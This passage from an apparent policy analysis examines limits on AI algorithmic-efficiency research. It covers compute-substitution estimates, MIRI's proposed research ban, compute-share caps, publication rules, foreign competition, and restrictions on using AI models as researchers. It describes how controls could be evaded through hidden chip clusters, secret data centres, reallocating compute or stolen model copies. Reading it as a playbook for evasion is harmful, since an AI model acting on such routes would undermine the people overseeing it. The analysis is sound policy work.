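The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. In the version that counts raw compute, the equation is

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is their wage and r is the price of compute. This gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

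The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. What counts is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is proportional to K/T, where T is its training compute. The equation becomes

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(T) + constant

and σ comes out at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for perfect complements. More researchers would then achieve nothing without more experiments.

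The versions give different results because they measure compute in different units, and so price it differently. Over the decade, raw compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought far more of it per person. By this measure, companies appear to have replaced expensive people with cheap chips. But the leading models also grew, so the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Measured in such experiments, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on an input that was becoming more expensive, as they would if researchers could not do without it.

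A simple calculation shows how much depends on the answer. In it, compute and researchers start out equally important, and the available compute, or the number of near-frontier experiments, falls to a tenth of its original level.

| σ | Research effort that remains | Researchers needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (raw compute) | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 (the dividing line) | 32% | 10 times as many |
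| 0 (near-frontier experiments) | 10% | No number is enough |

The data can't show which row is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost a third as much as its training compute, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate based on it "could be badly wrong".

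*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another estimate for the same year, in which final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute and experiments used 90%. Research compute would then be nine times training compute instead of a third of it. A wrong ratio would not distort the estimates of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

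The raw-compute result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1. With data only from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49.

Both economists co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get and compare their progress, or, more cheaply, ask managers what they could do with twice as much of either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a later model of AI research, acknowledges that experimental compute could be a bottleneck but leaves the question to future work.

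Neither version gives much reason to expect that a cap on training runs would slow efficiency research by itself. If progress depends on raw compute, the cap doesn't restrict research compute and may even free up more of it. If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, a cap that makes the largest runs ten times smaller lets the same research budget cover ten times as many experiments at the new frontier size. Researchers would mainly lose the chance to test methods that only show their advantage in bigger runs. A government that wanted to slow efficiency research would therefore have to restrict the research itself or the compute it uses.

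### Research that AI systems do

AI systems now do some of the work of finding better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several figures from 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reported that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain in a document published with its Claude Mythos Preview model, while technical workers surveyed by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

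All of these figures are self-reported by the companies and workers. More lines of code do not necessarily mean more discoveries, and OpenAI's 100-fold growth could be a rise from 0.1% of research compute to 10%, or from 0.01% to 1%. Still, all of the figures indicate that the use of AI in research is growing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also estimates that AI progress would accelerate without more people or chips if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports suggest that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

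AI systems are taking over part of the labour in efficiency research, and they need chips to run on. A cap on training runs does not limit this use of compute, because running a model is not training. A limit on all the compute a company uses for research would cover both the AI systems doing the research and the experiments.

### MIRI's ban on research

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in 2025 combines its low training cap with restrictions on research. Scher says it distinguishes controlled research, which would be legal if monitored, from banned research. The restrictions mainly target work likely to advance frontier AI, including research on general-purpose capabilities and possibly on better AI chips. They could also cover work that would make the agreement harder to enforce, such as methods for training one model across many scattered clusters.

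A company like OpenAI could keep serving its existing models but would have to stop trying to improve them. Developing a training procedure that halved the operations needed to train any language model would presumably be illegal. Barnett says the restrictions should ideally be narrow, so that people can still benefit from AI that isn't catastrophically dangerous. Scher doesn't specify the exact boundary and asks how governments could check that others were complying. He lists 28 mechanisms, some untested, for use against secret state projects, established AI companies and rogue academics.

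Established companies are the easiest to monitor. An AI program could read all their code, experiment logs and research documents and report only its findings about compliance, so inspectors would not see trade secrets. Auditors could also work inside the companies full-time, as US inspectors have at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers would register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publishing them.

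Inspectors would review the code of each training run on large monitored clusters for relevant methods that were not already known. This would make cheating less useful. Researchers with a few hidden chips might discover a better algorithm, but they would need many more chips to train a powerful model with it. If all large clusters were monitored, the researchers could not do this without revealing the algorithm.

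Secret projects are much harder to find. Scher says he knows of no method that could reliably detect every cluster of eight H100s, and that much hardware was enough for half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. Inspectors would have to rely instead on intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also demand access at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members such a right, although none has yet used it.

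Probably only tens of thousands of people have the skills that would make them worth monitoring. Scher also expects criminal penalties and social stigma to cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this informal estimate speculative. In the earlier example, a capability that needed 1,000 times the compute cap came within it after 6.3 years of threefold annual efficiency gains. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, that would take 63 years. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing nine tenths of them might slow progress less than tenfold. If progress slowed only with the square root of effort, the capability would come within the cap in about 20 years.

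Stigma would do little to slow a state that had decided to cheat, and it could keep its researchers in a classified programme. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban.

### Limiting the share of compute for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into improving capabilities, without restricting the content of research. That share includes compute used for training better models, experimenting with algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, and running AI systems to help with any of these.

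1. The company logs every job on its chips, recording the chip type, the time, the chip-hours and who started it. For research jobs it also stores the code and datasets. For requests to a model it records the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours, then classifies each job as capabilities work or something else, with a mixture of AI and human reviewers. It also estimates how much of its hardware was idle.
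3. It publishes the resulting shares, for example every two weeks, with its method, its likely error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In the paper's example of a company without a limit, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% serves customers but produces data that the company trains on, which appears to bring the capabilities share to 66%. The rest goes to safeguards, other research and idle chips. Under the limit, the capabilities share falls to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The company can therefore earn money from chips it is no longer allowed to use for research.

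A company can escape a training cap by moving compute from training runs to experiments, but this rule limits both. A better algorithm still lets the company train a better model within its 20%, but searching for one uses part of the same allowance.

The limit does not cover the number of researchers. With σ at 2.58 and the same starting assumption as before, a company could make up for a cut from 66% to 20% by doubling its research staff. If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, the company could shrink its largest training runs and its experiments together and keep running as many experiments as before. Its models would still be worse because they had less training compute, but its algorithms might improve almost as fast.

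A fixed share also allows more research as the company buys more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's compute grew at that rate and a limit cut the share used for capabilities work from 66% to 20%, the amount used for that work would return to its original level after one year. To keep it at the reduced level, a regulator would have to lower the share to about 6% after one year and 2% after two.

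Accurate disclosure matters more as the permitted share gets smaller. Dean and Larsen recommend disclosing the figures first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or another channel where a false statement brings real liability. They believe additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%. An error of six percentage points would hardly matter at a limit of 20%, but at a limit of 2% it would be three times the permitted amount.

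### Freedom to publish

A ban on efficiency research would restrict what people may write. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter From the New World, says that regulating algorithms means telling people the government will arrest them for publishing papers or code. Its author considers this legally and politically infeasible in the US, except under extreme interpretations of presidential power.

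Scher cites American precedents for secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act classifies information about nuclear weapon design by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of patent applications that affect national security. But those laws cover material that few people work with, while computer scientists routinely publish their papers and code. A better training method also has many more harmless uses than a bomb design. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse research controls to suppress legitimate work or persecute opponents, and calls for safeguards.

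The objection applies much less to a limit on research compute. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a researcher could still publish any idea, and an academic without a large cluster would be unaffected. The proposal would restrict some of what the company does with its own chips, which is a limit on business rather than speech. MIRI's ban would prevent more progress, but it requires governments to decide which ideas people may pursue.

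### Separating capabilities research from safety research

Many experiments help with both safety and capabilities. A better way to find errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could help researchers detect deception and make the model more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also makes models safer. They admit that the category is hard to define, but think the exact definition matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from work it classifies as something else. Under this rule, some valuable safety research would have to compete for the 20%.

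*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests using publication to avoid the problem. Companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to find a better algorithm would therefore pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

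Publication might lead a company to avoid using its best models and code in safety experiments, for fear of revealing them. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it if the work helps safety more than capabilities. In its modelling, it assumes that the 25% would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on them, which would double the amount the rule was supposed to allow.

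Publication also discourages a company from looking for more efficient methods, but it spreads any methods that researchers find by accident, including to developers trying to stay below a compute threshold.

### Research in other countries

If one country limits efficiency research, developers elsewhere can continue it. Barnett thinks America's rivals probably already have enough hardware for algorithmic innovation at its current scale, so export controls would not stop them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett also warns that a ban would be hard to sustain if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate with monitoring.

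Supporters of limits in the US reply that Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take around a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it would have fewer new models to distil and fewer algorithms to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US. It predicts that limits on American companies' compute or on their use of AI in research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

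These estimates support a limit that lasts for months, or perhaps a year. But they are guesses about how Chinese companies would behave in a situation that has never arisen, and a company that can no longer copy may do more of its own research. A limit meant to last years would need other countries to adopt it too, as MIRI's agreement assumes.

### When the researcher is a model

Monitoring people works less well once AI systems can do the research. A secret project could run copies of a model on a few chips instead of recruiting scarce experts, whom inspectors could interview or watch.

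The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback from each new model to the development of the next, and would matter most if that feedback were strong. Auditors would have to decide which of a model's tasks counted as AI research. The project thinks this is feasible with practice, at least inside companies that give auditors full access.

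Scher considers stricter measures, such as allowing chips to run only approved models or screening what people ask models to do. Governments could also try to prevent anyone from training a model that is good at AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of its training data and requiring it to score poorly on tests of research skill. He notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

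All of these measures depend on knowing where the chips and models are. If a capable research model existed when a ban began, a government that had stolen a copy could run it on hidden hardware. Scher doubts that companies' security could prevent a well-resourced state from stealing one. A ban on efficiency research would therefore be much easier to enforce if it began before such models existed.
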